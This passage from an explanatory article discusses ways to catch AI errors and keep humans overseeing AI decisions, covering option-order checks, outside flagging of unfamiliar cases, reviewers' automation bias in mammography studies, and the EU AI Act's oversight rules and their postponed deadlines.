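Swapping the order of the options takes less effort and can work well. Before Lewis and Mitchell reworded their stories, GPT-4 made mistakes only when the correct option came second, so asking in both orders and sending disagreements to a person would have caught every mistake. But this depends on GPT-4's tendency to choose the first option. A model that chooses the same wrong precedent in both orders will pass the check, and stronger models may make more of their mistakes that way.

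Asking for rival analogies addresses the coherent but wrong comparisons that reasoning models produced in the business problems. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) proposes that before relying on an AI's suggestion, researchers stop, look for another explanation that fits the facts equally well, and ask what observation would weaken the conclusion. The researchers then accept, revise, reject or defer the suggestion and record why. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Earlier experiments found that people rely less on bad AI advice when they have to think before accepting it, but nobody has yet tested the full procedure.

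Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn that objections a model raises in the same conversation may share the premise that needs questioning, and that too many alternatives can leave the user with no basis for choosing. The drone manufacturer would get more from asking a narrow question in a fresh conversation, such as which companies charge by use and also pay for repairs. That question leads to Rolls-Royce rather than razors, but the manufacturer has to realise that repairs matter before it can ask.

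The delegation example depends on flagging unfamiliar cases, but the obvious method, having the system report its own uncertainty, can fail. A car can't warn anyone about a construction zone it doesn't recognise. The method would have failed with the Llama models in Gamal Eldin's tests, which were almost as certain on questions far beyond their training as on familiar ones.

Flagging unfamiliar cases from outside the system avoids this problem. As part of its June changes, Waymo improved how it identifies planned construction zones in advance, which doesn't depend on a car detecting the cones. An insurer could similarly send every claim under a new policy to its staff, regardless of the AI's assessment. Such rules only cover unfamiliar cases that people can foresee, so they would miss a police officer who steps into the road and raises a hand.

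#### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Human review is the usual last resort, but its main weakness, which is well documented, is that reviewers tend to follow the AI even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

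Staff who defer to the AI can cancel the benefit of flagging unfamiliar cases well. Suppose the insurer recognises every unfamiliar claim and sends it to its staff with the AI's answer attached, and half the time they approve that answer without judging the claim themselves. Their error rate on these claims rises from 10 to 15 percent, halfway to the AI's rate. The total cost becomes 15.95, the same as when half the unfamiliar claims never reached the staff. This is again more than it would cost to have the staff work without AI.

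One remedy is to hide the AI's answer from reviewers until they have formed their own. In ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader, and any scan it scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading, but it saves no reading time, whereas the Swedish trial's method saved 44 percent. An organisation that adopted AI to save work will be tempted to use the Swedish method, even though it exposes reviewers more to the AI's opinion.

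Human review is also difficult when time is short. Waymo's June changes gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone, but a car at freeway speed covers about 30 metres every second, which leaves staff little time to respond. Review works best where a decision can wait, as with a mammogram, an insurance claim or a legal brief.

#### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and courts. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules on courts cover AI that helps a judge research and apply the law, but generally not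 the same tool when a lawyer uses it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since most radiologists already know that software can be wrong. The article on oversight also sets no minimum share of errors for a reviewer to catch, so an organisation could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to overrule the system and never learn whether she notices its mistakes. It could find out the way Dratsch and colleagues did, by occasionally giving her a case in which the system's answer is deliberately wrong, and making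 sure that nobody acts on the result.
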